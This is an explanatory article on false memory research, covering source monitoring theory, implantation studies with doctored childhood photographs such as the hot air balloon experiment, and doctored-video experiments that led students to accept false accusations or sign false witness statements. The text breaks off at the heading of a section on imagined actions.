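# Doctored photos and videos, false memories, and AI-edited personal media

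## How memories are attributed to the past, and how false ones are studied

A false memory is an experience of remembering an event that did not happen, or a detail that was not there. Psychologists have been producing false memories in experiments for decades, at first with word lists and misleading questions about films, and from the 1990s with invented stories about a person's childhood. In 2002, researchers in New Zealand and Canada instead showed adults doctored photographs of themselves as children on a hot air balloon ride they had never taken. Later experiments used doctored video. Face-swap apps have since let people with no training do this kind of editing, as Murphy, Ching and colleagues noted in *Face/Off* (2023).

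Generative AI tools can now add people to a family snapshot, remove them, or animate the picture. AI systems also write the summaries and logs that people use to judge what other AI systems did. In both cases, people rely on a record that may be wrong about the past. How much it can mislead them depends on how people normally decide whether something that comes to mind really happened.

### Remembering as reconstruction

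People recall an event by piecing it together from stored fragments, general knowledge and inference. *Visual memory* (Woodman and Polyn, 2026) describes how existing memories also shape the way people interpret and store new images. In a 1981 experiment, people who had waited briefly in an office later remembered books that were not there, because offices usually have books, and failed to remember a skull that was there.

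*Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry by Johnson and Mitchell, recounts that experiment and sets out the theory that most researchers in this field use to explain such errors. Source monitoring is judging where a mental image or idea came from, such as experience, imagination or a picture. In their example, someone tries to work out whether they took their pill this morning or only thought about taking it. The image of swallowing the pill isn't labeled as real or imagined, so they judge it by its features. Things people have done tend to leave more sensory detail and a firmer sense of place and time, while things they have imagined tend to leave more trace of the effort of imagining. If the image is sharp, the person concludes that they took the pill.

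This usually works without deliberate thought. But some imagined events are vivid, some real ones are faint, and a memory of taking yesterday's pill can look much like one of taking today's. The person can also check more slowly, by reasoning that the packet ran out last night, so the image must come from another day. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people do this mostly when a mistake would have serious consequences. Errors are more common when the possible sources resemble each other, when attention is divided, when time is short, or when the person needs little evidence to accept something as a memory.

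According to the theory, false memories come from the same processes as true ones. *False Memories, Psychology of*, another encyclopedia article, makes the same point. On average, people rate their false memories as having less sensory detail than their true ones, but the ratings overlap, so vividness cannot show whether a particular memory is true.

### Believing and remembering

People believe many things about their own lives that they do not remember. Someone may believe they visited New York at age two because their parents told them and there are pictures, but not remember the trip. If the trip never took place, they hold a false belief, meaning they accept that it happened without any experience of remembering it.

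In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review of experiments on adults, Brewin and Andrews (2016) distinguish between believing that an event occurred, having a recollective experience of it (usually a visual image), and being confident that the image is faithful to what happened. They would reserve the term "full memory" for a recollective experience that the person is confident is accurate.

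People can recollect an event without believing that it happened, and the reverse is also possible. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a detailed memory of someone trying to kidnap him when he was two. Thirteen years later he learned that the story was false and stopped believing it, but he continued to see the scene. Researchers call this a nonbelieved memory. Brewin and Andrews cite experiments in which researchers told people that a childhood experience, such as receiving an enema, had been very common. Participants became more willing to believe that it had happened to them, but they did not start to remember it. Belief and recollection seem to be influenced by different things. An event's plausibility strongly predicts whether people believe it happened and only weakly predicts whether they recollect it, while sensory detail and emotion predict recollection but not belief.

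This matters a lot for doctored photographs, because people can believe an event happened on the evidence of a photograph alone. A participant who sees a doctored picture of themselves somewhere may reasonably conclude that they must have been there, but that answer doesn't show that they remember it.

### How a suggestion can turn into a memory

The psychologist Ira Hyman and colleagues proposed that people come to remember events an experimenter has made up in three steps. They must first accept that the event is plausible. They then build an image of it and a story around it. Finally, they make a source monitoring error, mistaking the image and story for a real experience.

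Hyman's experiments, which Loftus and Pickrell describe in *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), show how people build false memories. The researchers asked students about real childhood events and an invented one, such as spilling a punch bowl on the bride's parents at a wedding. Nobody recalled the invented event in the first interview. By the third, held two days later, 13 participants (25%) recalled something of it. One of them first said "I have no clue" but by the second interview was describing an outdoor wedding, children running around, a big mess and a telling-off. The student could have drawn most of these details from general knowledge of weddings and of being a child at one, and attached them to the suggested accident.

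Hyman's account explains less about why people give up their first, correct answer. For that, many researchers turn to Giuliana Mazzoni and Irving Kirsch's metacognitive model, which concerns people's beliefs about their own minds. Mazzoni and Kirsch (2002), in *Autobiographical memories and beliefs*, open with a mistake of their own. When they returned a rental car, Mazzoni clearly remembered handing over her credit card at the start of the rental, and Kirsch agreed that she had. The agency had in fact taken his. They argue that people answer questions about their past by weighing both the information they have at that moment and their beliefs about how memory works.

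Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, explain what this implies for someone who hears a false claim about themselves. At first the person may reject the claim, because they know something that rules it out or because they don't remember the event, or they may be unsure. Further false information can make them doubt their memory, and they then use other people, documents and pictures to infer whether the event happened.

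People's main defence against a false suggestion is the thought "I would remember that". They readily reject a suggestion when they judge that their lack of memory is evidence against it. That evidence is weak for a supposed outing at the age of five, since adults have forgotten most of what they did at that age, but it should be strong for something they supposedly did this morning. Nash and Wade point out that memories of the past year tend to be rich in detail, so people should be suspicious if they can't remember a supposedly recent event. Someone who often forgets things has less reason to rely on a missing memory as evidence, however recent the supposed event.

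The metacognitive steps can produce a false belief without any imagery, whereas Hyman's account requires the person to mistake an image for experience. So a doctored picture that only persuades people should raise belief but have little effect on recollection, while one that also supplies material for imagination should raise both. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes if they record only whether participants went along with the suggestion.

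### Misinformation studies

In a misinformation study, people see something real, then meet a wrong version of it, and then take a test on the original. The best-known early example, Loftus and Palmer's *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), tested the wording of a question. In the first experiment, 45 students watched short films of traffic accidents and estimated how fast the cars had been going. Their estimates averaged 40.8 miles per hour when the question used "smashed into" and 34.0 when it used "hit". In a second experiment, 150 students watched one crash and were asked a week later whether they had seen broken glass, although there was none. Sixteen of the 50 who had read "smashed" said yes, compared with seven of the 50 who had read "hit" and six of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Since about one person in eight reported glass without being asked about speed,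 the verb accounts for perhaps ten of the sixteen.

Loftus and Palmer took the reports of broken glass as a sign that the verb had changed the memory itself, not just raised people's speed estimates. Students who had come to think of the crash as severe may instead have inferred that there was probably glass and ticked "yes" on that basis. In the terms above, this would be a false belief.

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) designed a stricter test in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign and then hit a pedestrian. A questionnaire afterward mentioned either the right sign or the wrong one in passing. Twenty minutes later, the students saw both versions of the slide side by side and picked the one they had seen before. Of those who had read about the right sign,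 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had read about the wrong one. Guessing would have produced 50%.

To check whether the misled students remembered the true sign and were just going along with the questionnaire, Loftus and colleagues repeated the procedure with 90 students. They then explained the purpose of the study and asked each student which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Seventeen students had received the wrong sign and chosen wrongly. Only 12% of them could give both answers correctly, so deliberate compliance explains few of the errors. It is harder to establish what had happened to the original memory. The wrong sign might have replaced the right one, outcompeted it, or filled a gap where no sign had registered. Loftus and colleagues argue from further experiments that most people did take in the sign when they saw it. But students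 who read nothing about any sign were doing no better than guessing within two days. A misleading question caused more errors when students read it just before the test than when they read it just after the slides.

This design is strong because researchers know exactly what people saw and can measure how much the wrong information changed their answers by comparing misled participants with others who were not misled. However, researchers usually change only a detail, often a trivial one, of something the person really witnessed shortly before. A student who mixes up two road signs might still reject the suggestion of an accident that never happened.

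### Implantation studies

Implantation studies test whether people can come to remember an entire event that never happened. Researchers get a few true stories from a participant's family, add an invented one, and ask the participant to recall them all, usually over several interviews. The first widely known experiment of this kind was the "lost in the mall" study by Loftus and Pickrell. They gave 24 adults a booklet describing three true childhood events and a false one, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall or large store at about five, cried, and returned to the family with an elderly woman's help. In the booklet, seven participants claimed to remember the false event, fully or in part. One no longer did at the first interview, and the other six (25%) still did at the second. Participants remembered 68% of the true events. Among the five people with complete ratings, the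 false memories were less clear, averaging 2.8 out of 10 in the first interview and 3.6 in the second, compared with 6.3 for their true memories. When the researchers revealed that one event was false, 19 of the 24 participants correctly identified it, some by elimination.

Loftus and Pickrell claimed only an "existence proof" and explicitly made no claim about what share of people could be misled. That caution was appropriate, because an implantation study can show that some people will describe an entire event that an experimenter made up, but its percentages are much harder to interpret. Usually the only evidence that the event never happened is a relative's word, and most children get lost at some point, if only for a minute. Loftus and Pickrell reply that they asked about a particular place, companions and rescuer, which is fair, but a participant could still be adding the suggested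 details to a memory of a real episode. These studies also often lack a suitable comparison group, and participants are under some social pressure because a friendly researcher keeps asking them to try harder.

Counting false memories is also difficult. In most implantation studies, researchers rather than participants decide what qualifies as a memory. Under one of the stricter schemes that Brewin and Andrews list, a clear false memory requires the person to report the invented event itself, elaborate on it consistently, and state that they remember it. A partial false memory requires elaboration and some talk of remembering, but no memory of the central event. Loftus and Pickrell used a looser standard, counting speculation about how and when the event might have happened as partial recall. The same 25% rate may therefore describe quite different states of mind under different schemes.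 Researchers still dispute how to code the mall study. An Irish team repeated it in 2023 and coded 35% of participants as having a false memory, but in *Lost in the Mall?* Andrews and Brewin went back to the transcripts and questioned the coding.

### What a photograph might add

There are good reasons to expect a doctored photograph to produce false memories more effectively than a story, and one is its authority. People tend to treat a photograph as a piece of the past, and Nash and Wade cite evidence that visual material persuades people more than verbal material does, in both legal and everyday decisions. A doctored photograph should therefore help people accept that the event is plausible, which is the first step in Hyman's account. It also gives people who doubt their memory something outside themselves to rely on.

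The other reason is that the picture supplies detail, so a person who has seen it does not have to invent the scene. *When Photographs Create False Memories*, a review article, hypothesizes that a doctored photograph helps people imagine further details, which they later confuse with reality. The picture's genuine parts may also contribute. Loftus and Pickrell suggest that people can mistake the familiarity of elements in a story for a sign that the event took place, and a picture assembled from real family snapshots contains familiar faces.

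But a photograph's detail can also make a false memory less likely. A story about a day at the fair lets listeners imagine their own family car and the coat they actually wore. A photograph shows a particular car and coat, and if either is wrong, the person has a reason to object. They might also recognise the snapshot from which the experimenter cut their face. People remember pictures very well. Woodman and Polyn describe a study in which people looked at 10,000 magazine pictures over three days and could still recognise more than 90% of those tested a week later. Recognising a whole picture is easier than spotting a piece of one inside a new scene, so people are probably less likely to recognise the original snapshot than that figure suggests. *When Photographs Create False Memories* allows that photographs can both feed the imagination and constrain it.

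People also know that pictures can be doctored. In 2008, Nash and Wade asked 66 volunteers to list photo and video editing programs; 75% could name at least one, and half had edited digital media themselves.

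## The case that a fake photograph can create a childhood memory

Kimberley Wade and Maryanne Garry of Victoria University of Wellington, New Zealand, published the hot air balloon experiment in 2002 with Don Read and Stephen Lindsay of the University of Victoria, Canada. It was the first known memory implantation study to use a doctored photograph, according to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a review for expert witnesses.

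Wade's team argued that a doctored photograph can lead adults to remember a childhood event that never happened. They proposed that people accept the photograph as proof of the event and then imagine most of what they come to remember. The experiment is good evidence that this can happen but weaker evidence for their explanation, because everyone who saw the fake photograph also did exercises that can encourage false memories even without a photograph.

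### The procedure

The participants were 20 university students, ten men and ten women aged 18 to 28, who had never been in a hot air balloon or taken a psychology class. A different relative recruited each one and supplied family photographs of the participant between the ages of four and eight. For each participant, the researchers picked three photographs that showed real events, such as birthday parties and family holidays. They then used Photoshop to cut the child and at least one family member out of other snapshots and paste them into a picture of a balloon. Each participant got a booklet of the four pictures in black and white, with the fake always third.

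The researchers chose a balloon ride because it could have happened to any child in New Zealand, which has several balloon festivals a year and dozens of operators, and because relatives would be sure to know about it. This makes it a better test than getting lost in a mall. A child can hardly go up in a balloon without their parents' consent, whereas parents may never learn that a child was lost for a minute, or may forget it.

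Wade interviewed each participant three times over 7 to 16 days. Participants were told that the study was about how and why people reminisce about childhood. In the first interview, Wade showed them one photograph at a time, asked for everything they could remember about the event, however trivial, and followed up with questions. Participants also rated their confidence that the event had happened.

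When participants could not remember an event, which was usually the balloon ride, Wade reassured them that many people can't recall childhood events at first because they haven't thought about them for so long. They then spent a few minutes trying to remember. If they still couldn't, Wade told them that the study was also testing ways of retrieving memories and began a guided imagery exercise. Participants closed their eyes and pictured being back in the balloon. For a minute they thought about how the ride might have felt, who else was in the basket, the weather and the view below. The photograph lay in front of them throughout the discussion. Afterward they took the booklet home, with instructions to spend a few minutes each night trying to recall whatever they had forgotten.

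The second interview, three to seven days later, was short. Wade asked whether participants had remembered anything more and repeated the guided imagery. The third interview came after another three to seven days and followed the same steps as the first. At the end, Wade revealed that one of the photographs was fake.

### Results

None of the 20 participants remembered the ride when they first saw the photograph. By the end of the first interview, seven had a clear or partial false memory of it, and by the third interview ten did. Participants recalled 56 of the 60 real events in the first interview and 58 in the third.

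Five coders sorted the accounts of the balloon ride into four categories. They followed strict criteria from Hyman's research for clear and partial false memories. A clear one had to include details that were not in the photograph, and a partial one lacked any memory of the ride itself. The coders used "trying to recall" for people who described images of the ride without claiming them as memories, and "no memory" for people who did not try to recall the ride. They agreed on 85% of their classifications and put the disputed cases in the most cautious category. Two of the coders were Wade and Garry, so the coding was not independent of the researchers' expectations.

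| Category | Participants, end of interview 1 | Participants, interview 3 | Mean confidence that the ride happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear false memory | 1 | 4 | 66.7% |
| Partial false memory | 6 | 6 | 25.0% |
| Trying to recall | 3 | 5 | 20.0% |
| No memory | 10 | 5 | 0% |

Participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale from 0% to 100%, so the average for clear false memories corresponds to a five. Their confidence in real events they recalled averaged 90.8%. Even the people with clear false memories were therefore less sure of the balloon ride than people usually were of real events, and those with partial false memories thought the ride probably had not happened.

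Public summaries have tended to leave this out. *Photoshop Your Past*, a news item from the Association for Psychological Science, reported that half the participants "remembered" the ride, often in rich detail. That figure combines the four clear cases with the six partial ones. Drouin and colleagues note that researchers often add the two categories together despite warnings against doing so. Researchers also disagree about whether partial cases are memories at all, as part of a wider dispute over coding. But the four clear cases are enough to support the claim that a false memory can form in this way.

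The first interview seems to have been decisive. All ten people who had at least begun to describe images of the ride by the end of that interview finished the study with a clear or partial false memory. None of the other ten did, although five of them had started trying to recall the ride by the third interview. The experiment can't show whether early imagining caused the later memories or was just a sign of who was inclined to go along with the suggestion.

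### From no memory to a story

One participant with a clear false memory, S.B., at first had "no memory whatsoever" of the balloon ride. S.B. recognised the child in the picture but had never thought of having been in a balloon, and was annoyed at not remembering. During the guided imagery, S.B. speculated about where the ride could have happened and who would have been there. By the third interview, S.B. was "pretty certain" that it had taken place at the local school in form one, the equivalent of sixth grade. S.B. said that people could go up about 20 metres for $10 or so, and thought that it was a Saturday and that both parents had come along. S.B. also described their mother being on the ground, taking a photo.

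Much of this looks like inference. Someone must have taken the picture, and a mother is a good guess. S.B. was still trying to work out the date from a sister's age, and the date doesn't fit the photograph, because the researchers used pictures of children aged four to eight and children in form one are about 11. But S.B., who had never thought of such a ride before, now gave it a place, a price and a day of the week, none of which came from the picture.

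F.J., who ended with a partial false memory, was more suspicious. F.J. had never seen the photograph before and at first could only assume that the ride had taken place at a city fair that used to have balloons. By the third interview F.J. could see a road, people and a big paddock, but felt as if "my mind's playing tricks on me" and did not know whether this was remembering or just thinking about the ride. F.J. was trying to work out where the images came from, a process called source monitoring. The fair may well have been a real memory, in which case F.J. was attaching an invented event to a remembered place.

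After learning that one photograph was a fake, a third participant, A.G., said "I still feel in my head that I actually was there". A.G. also described seeing indistinct images of the ride. This is close to a nonbelieved memory, and it is hard to explain as politeness, because someone who was only trying to please the interviewer could have stopped once Wade revealed the trick.

In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues report similar accounts from a later experiment, in which 53 people saw a doctored photograph of a balloon ride and read a description of the ride. One participant, who saw the photograph first, described a planned family day with a picnic in a park and then the balloon ride, and remembered being frightened of the balloon's driver without knowing why. Another, who read the description first, remembered looking up at the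 flame, feeling its heat and noticing that the man working it wore gloves.

### Where the details came from

To measure how much participants took from the photographs, Wade's team split their accounts into clauses and checked whether each detail about the event could have come just from looking at the picture. On average, fewer than 30% of the clauses contained such details, for both real and fake photographs and in both the first and third interviews. In the first interview, participants relied on the real and fake photographs to about the same extent. By the third, their accounts of the balloon ride contained less information from the photograph than their accounts of real events did. The researchers did not find this surprising, since most of the detail in the fake picture was unfamiliar to the participants.

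They then sorted the details that did not come from the balloon photograph into three groups: the setting (such as where and when the ride took place), feelings, and perceptions such as sights and sounds. Participants said most about the setting. Between the first and third interviews, the share of details about feelings grew, the share about the setting shrank, and the share about perceptions stayed the same. Sensory detail plays a part in source monitoring, so one might have expected the share about perceptions to grow as the false memories developed.

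The researchers concluded that the photograph had "planted the seed" of a false memory. On their account, participants accepted the photograph as authoritative evidence, then drew most of the memory's content from the guided imagery, their imagination and real events in their lives. Participants' remarks in the first interview support this reading, as they often said something like "Well, it's a photograph, so it must have happened".

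The clause analysis shows that participants were not just describing the picture, but it is weaker evidence that the picture served as proof that the event happened. Participants also drew less than 30% of the content of their accounts of real events from the photographs. The photograph was in full view, so they had little need to tell Wade what was in it. The guided imagery had also asked them to think about their companions, the weather and the view, which would have encouraged them to talk about more than the picture.

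The confidence ratings fit even less well with the idea that the photograph served as proof. The five participants with no memory of the ride gave it a 0% chance of having happened, and the five who were trying to recall it gave it 20%. If the photograph alone had convinced them, they should have believed in the ride even without remembering it. They may, however, have taken the question to be about their memory rather than the event. In the later experiment, independent judges read the transcripts and rated 83% of participants as having a moderate or strong belief in the ride, but by then Wade and colleagues had also given everyone the written description. So the photograph seems to have persuaded some people strongly and others hardly at all. For some participants, the sense of remembering may also have come first and convinced them that the picture was real.

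### A replication in Norway

Miriam Johnson of OsloMet, a university in Oslo, and 13 co-authors published a replication in 2023. They replaced the balloon with a ride on a Viking ship and again tested 20 students, half of them women. Drouin and colleagues report that four participants had a false memory of the ride at the first interview (one clear, three partial) and eight did by the third (six clear, two partial). Participants recalled 87% of the real events at first and 95% by the end. They also added images, feelings and connected stories that went well beyond the photograph, as the New Zealanders had.

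The Norwegian study is useful support for the original because a different team got a similar result with another event in another country, two decades later, when people were much more used to edited pictures. It also had more cases coded as clear, although the two teams may have drawn the line between clear and partial differently. But because it repeated the original procedure, it cannot settle what the photograph contributed.

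### How large the effect might be

With 20 people in each experiment, the percentages are only rough estimates. A 95% confidence interval expresses how rough. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives the interval for a proportion p observed in n people as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

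In the two experiments together, 18 of 40 participants (45%) had a clear or partial false memory, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of about 31% to 60%. In the New Zealand experiment alone, 10 of 20 did, with an interval of roughly 30% to 70%.

The rate is less certain under the narrower definition, which counts only clear false memories. Four of 20 people had one, or 20%, with an interval from about 8% to 42%. Adding the six Norwegian cases makes ten of 40, or 25%, with an interval from about 14% to 40%.

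These intervals account only for chance in who took part. The participants were university students, and relatives had recruited those in New Zealand, but the intervals are calculated as if the students were a random sample of some larger group. They are also valid only if the coders' decisions were correct. The intervals show how often false memories follow a whole programme of interviews, imagery and practice at home, not how often someone who comes across a fake picture of themselves would start to remember the scene.

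### The missing comparison group

The most serious gap in the New Zealand experiment is that Wade's team did not question anyone about a balloon ride without showing them a photograph. Participants remembered real events, but that doesn't show how many people would have "remembered" the ride if the team had merely told them about it and then led them through the same exercises.

Guided imagery may have inflated that number, because it is a powerful technique even without a photograph. Brewin and Andrews compared implantation studies with and without it. In the 12 that used it, an average of 46% of participants reported at least a vague recollection of the false event, compared with 27% in the eight that did not. These studies differed in other ways too, but Hyman and Pentland tested imagery directly, using the story of the spilled punch bowl and no doctored photograph. Of the students who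 only thought about the event, 12% reported some recollection of it, compared with 36% of those who also imagined it. Given these figures, 50% for a photograph with guided imagery is not unusually high.

The timing of the false reports also suggests that the guided-imagery exercises contributed to them. In the 2002 experiment, no participants remembered the ride when they first saw the picture. In the later experiment, Wade and colleagues found that nobody reported anything false in the first interview until the guided imagery began. Another balloon study in Brewin and Andrews' review alternated false stories with doctored photographs and did not use guided imagery. About 24% of its 58 participants reported some recollection, but only 5% reported more than images.

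Experiments that kept the imagery exercise constant and changed the picture provide better evidence that photographs contribute something. Hessen-Kayfitz and Scoboria showed 82 students doctored photographs of a balloon ride and varied the self-relevant and familiar details in them. Brewin and Andrews report that between 24% and 47% of the students had some recollection of the ride, depending on the version. If the photograph had been only a reason to do the imagery exercise, its details should have made little difference.

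Lindsay and four colleagues came closest to supplying the missing group, though they used a genuine photograph. They told 45 students a false story about putting Slime, a green toy goo, in a teacher's desk, and used guided imagery with all of them. Some students also saw a real photograph of their school class from the time. Not counting those who described only images, 65% of the students who saw the photograph recalled the prank, compared with 23% of those who did not. The photograph was not evidence of the prank, so it probably worked by reminding students of real faces and surroundings from which they could build the scene. A doctored balloon photograph might work the same way, whether or not it also serves as proof.

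To measure what the fake photograph itself adds, researchers need at least two comparison groups that go through the same interviews, imagery and nightly practice. One group would be told that the balloon ride had happened but see no picture of it, which would test whether the photograph has more effect than a plain statement. The other would be asked to imagine a childhood balloon ride, with no claim that it took place. Researchers have since compared doctored photographs with written stories, and the photographs did not produce more false memories.

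## The case that fake video can change what people believe they did or saw

Doctored video can mislead people even about something they did the same day, which should be much harder than misleading them about a balloon ride in early childhood. Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade of the University of Warwick in England accused students of breaking the rules of a task they had finished two or three hours earlier. Most of those who saw a doctored video of themselves came to believe the accusation, but very few described how they had broken the rules. Later experiments used doctored video to get people to testify against someone else, and to make them think they had performed small actions such as clapping or saluting.

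### An accusation about the same morning

Nash and Wade recruited 30 students for their first experiment and told them it was about gambling with physical and electronic credit. Each student sat alone at a computer with two piles of fake money, one to gamble with and one for the bank, and bet on their answers to 15 general knowledge questions. The computer showed a green tick and an instruction to take money from the bank after a right answer, or a red cross and an instruction to pay money back after a wrong one. A video camera recorded the whole session.

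After the student left, the researchers took a clip of 10 to 20 seconds in which the student correctly collected some winnings, and replaced the green tick on the monitor with a red cross. The rest of the clip was genuine, so a real memory of taking the money would not contradict it. The student had seen the original symbol briefly, among 14 others.

When the student came back for what was supposed to be a second gambling task, the experimenter said that the video showed them taking money after a wrong answer. The experimenter added that this had made their data useless, along with the data of the next participant, who had started with the wrong sum. Half of the students then watched the doctored clip, while the other half were only told that it existed. Nash and Wade compared the two groups partly because police in the United States can legally tell suspects they have evidence that does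 not exist.

The experimenter then asked the student to sign a handwritten confession, which meant losing the £6 fee for taking part. A student who refused would have to meet the professor in charge, who would decide whether to pay. The experimenter warned students who refused that the professor would probably not pay them because the video was so clear, and asked them once more to sign.

A person might sign under those conditions without believing the confession. To find out whether the students had internalized the accusation, meaning they had come to believe it, Nash and Wade sent them to a waiting room. There, a confederate of the researchers, posing as another participant, asked them why they had come. Unless they clearly denied the act, she also asked whether they could remember how it had happened. A hidden recorder captured the conversation.

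Two observers read the transcripts without knowing who had seen the video. They counted a student as fully internalizing the act if the student said they had done it, and as partially internalizing it if the student said they might have. They also looked for confabulation, meaning that the student described how the act came about as if it were fact, rather than speculating about how it could have. When the observers disagreed, the more cautious category was used.

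A single slip in this task is fairly believable, especially since students got about ten of the 15 questions wrong. For the second experiment, Nash and Wade therefore accused 30 new students of wrongly taking money three times, and doctored three clips for those who would see the video. Twenty outside volunteers had rated, from 1 to 7, how plausible it would be to wrongly take the money and not remember it. Their average rating was 3.30 for one mistake and 1.75 for three.

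| Group (15 students each) | Signed at first request | Signed at second request | Partial internalization | Full internalization | Speculated about how it happened | Full confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, told about a video | 11 | 4 | 1 | 9 (60%) | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment 1, saw the video | 15 | 0 | 5 | 10 (67%) | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment 2, told about a video | 12 | 2 | 7 | 2 (13%) | 0 | 0 |
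| Experiment 2, saw the video | 14 | 0 | 2 | 11 (73%) | 3 | 2 |

Fifty-eight of the 60 students signed a confession, so it is hard to judge the video's effect from how many signed. However, students who had seen the video tended to sign sooner.

The conversations are more informative, but the two experiments had somewhat different results. In the first, seeing the video made almost no difference to full internalization, but five students who had only heard about the video showed no sign of believing the accusation, compared with none of those who had watched it. In the second, the video moved students from thinking they might have done it to believing they had. The difference in full internalization was statistically significant only in the second experiment (p = .003), while the difference in partial and full internalization combined was significant only in the first (p = .04). Across both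 experiments, 21 of the 30 students who saw a video fully internalized the act, compared with 11 of the 30 who only heard about one.

The groups also had only 15 people each, so chance could have shifted the results a lot. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's formula) for the 73% in the second experiment is about 48% to 89%, and for the 13% it is about 4% to 38%. These intervals don't overlap, so the video very probably did strengthen belief in the less plausible accusation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

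Among students who only heard about the video, the share who were convinced fell from 60% for one slip to 13% for three. Students who watched the clips were about as convinced of three slips as of one. If this pattern is real, seeing the evidence matters most when the claim is hard to accept. However, the one-slip and three-slip results come from separate experiments, and the second also had slightly easier questions and gave students more money to gamble with.

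### Convinced by the video without remembering

One student who had seen the video told the confederate about taking the money and called the video proof. When the confederate asked whether the student remembered it happening, the student said, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." Researchers in this field would call this a false belief without a false memory. The inference was sensible, since the student had no reason to suspect a university researcher of forging a video and had only a hazy impression of 15 quick bets to weigh against it. Mazzoni and Kirsch's metacognitive model describes this kind of reasoning from outside evidence.

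Only three of the 30 students who watched a video described how the act had come about. One of them said that the two piles of money were close together and that it was easy to get confused. Even this could be an explanation the student thought up afterward rather than a memory. The coding is also uncertain, because in the first experiment the observers' agreement on confabulation was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of .47, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nash and Wade suspected that people who had seen the video would have formed memories if given more time and told to imagine the act, but they considered it unethical to leave students under the accusation for that long.

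The evidence that the students believed their confessions is harder to assess. Nash and Wade argue that students had no reason to pretend to the confederate, who seemed unconnected to the study. Many were also astonished to learn the truth, and one said "I really thought I did that". But most of the students had just signed a confession. Telling a stranger "I took money when I shouldn't have" was the simplest way to explain why they were in a waiting room, and taking it back would have meant admitting they had signed something untrue. Nash and Wade themselves recommend finding measures based on what people do rather than how they phrase things.

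This objection applies more to the overall rates than to the difference between the groups. Students who had only heard about the video had signed the same confession and talked to the same confederate, so a wish to seem consistent would have affected them too. It therefore cannot easily explain why 11 of the students who saw the clips fully accepted the three-part accusation, compared with two of those who had only heard about the video.

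A more serious gap is that Nash and Wade had no comparison group that was accused without any evidence, so the experiments can't show how many students would have believed they took the money just because an experimenter said so. Nash and Wade reply that many of the students who had only heard about the video said they would not have believed the accusation without it. They also cite earlier research suggesting that false evidence makes people internalize an accusation more than the accusation alone does. The best-known example is a 1996 experiment by Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, who accused people of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Half of the participants also faced a false eyewitness. Of those who faced the witness after a fast-paced task, all confessed and 65% told another person that they had pressed the key.

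Kassin and Kiechel's participants saw the computer crash, so they knew something had gone wrong and only had to accept the blame. The students in the gambling experiment had noticed nothing wrong, so they had to take the researchers' word both that the act had happened and that they had done it.

### Signing a statement against someone else

People may be willing to confess to a small mistake because the consequences for them are small. Accusing someone else could be different, since that person will be punished. In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, Wade, Green and Nash (2010) adapted the gambling task to test this. Sixty people each played beside a partner who was secretly a member of the research team, and they shared a bank. The partner played honestly, but the researchers doctored the footage so that the partner seemed to be keeping money that should have gone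 back.

Every participant later heard that their partner had cheated. A third of them watched the doctored video, a third were told that the cheating had been caught on camera, and a third heard nothing about a video. The confession experiments had no comparison group like this last one. The researchers asked all the participants to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating, but only if they had really seen it, and told them that the statement could be used to discipline the partner.

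People who had seen the video were three times as likely to sign as people in the other two groups. According to the University of Warwick press release *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, nearly 40% of them signed at first and another 10% when asked again. The release gives a rate of 10% for people who had only heard about the video and about 5% for those who had not heard about it.

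These figures imply a ratio well above three, probably because the two lower figures count only the first request. A later paper from the same laboratory gives the overall rate of signing as 28%, or 17 of 60 people. If about ten of the 20 people who saw the video signed, about seven of the other 40 must have signed too (18%). Seeing the video would then have raised the rate from roughly one in six to one in two. That is still a large effect, and merely mentioning a video seems to have done little.

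The experiment does not establish the press release's further claim that almost half of those who saw the footage were prepared to believe it over what they had seen themselves. Participants were busy with their own screens and bets, and many may never have noticed what their partner was doing. For them, the video would have filled a gap instead of overriding a memory. Others may have signed because they were sure that the partner was guilty and did not take the words "I witnessed" very literally. Signing for either reason would still be a serious matter in a real investigation, because a court would treat the video and the witness's account as separate evidence even though the account came entirely from the video.

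*Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations* (Wright, Nash and Wade, 2015) showed how much this willingness depends on the person asking. The study used a similar procedure with 72 students and staff. Before the gambling task, the experimenter spent about five minutes either chatting warmly with the participant or being cold and monosyllabic. She behaved the same way when they returned about four hours later. She then told everyone that a video showed their partner cheating, and showed half the participants the doctored clip. She also said that disciplinary action would let her claim back the money spent on that day's participants, so anyone who signed would be doing her a favour.

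Of the participants, 38 (53%) signed, although the experimenter had told them to sign only if they had seen the cheating themselves. Seeing the video roughly tripled the odds of signing (the reported odds ratio was 3.14). If the groups were equal in size, 24 of the 36 people who saw the video signed, compared with 14 of the 36 who only heard about it. A friendly experimenter had an effect of the same size.

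At the first request, the effects of the video and the experimenter's friendliness overlapped. The odds ratios imply that among people who had only heard about the video, one of 18 signed for the cold experimenter and eight of 18 for the friendly one. Among those who had seen it, the numbers were eight and nine. Wright and colleagues suggest that a friendly manner and a video both make the accusation seem credible, so each adds less when the other is present. They are cautious about this explanation because the overlap was no longer significant after the second request. The difference in friendliness was also greater than most people would meet in daily life, because the researchers replaced 21 participants whose ratings of the experimenter did not fit her role, 20 of them in the cold groups.

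If five minutes of small talk can get people to sign as effectively as a forged video, a signature is a poor guide to what someone remembers. When a confederate again got people talking in a waiting room afterward, only seven of the 38 signers (18%) made up details of the cheating. One claimed to have noticed the partner "scooping up a lot of money". But people made up details in all four conditions, including those where nobody had seen a video, so the doctored clip cannot be the whole reason.

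### Actions that people never performed

The gambling experiments relied on what people signed or told a stranger. In another set of studies, people rated their beliefs and memories separately, which makes these studies a better test of whether doctored video can produce false memories.

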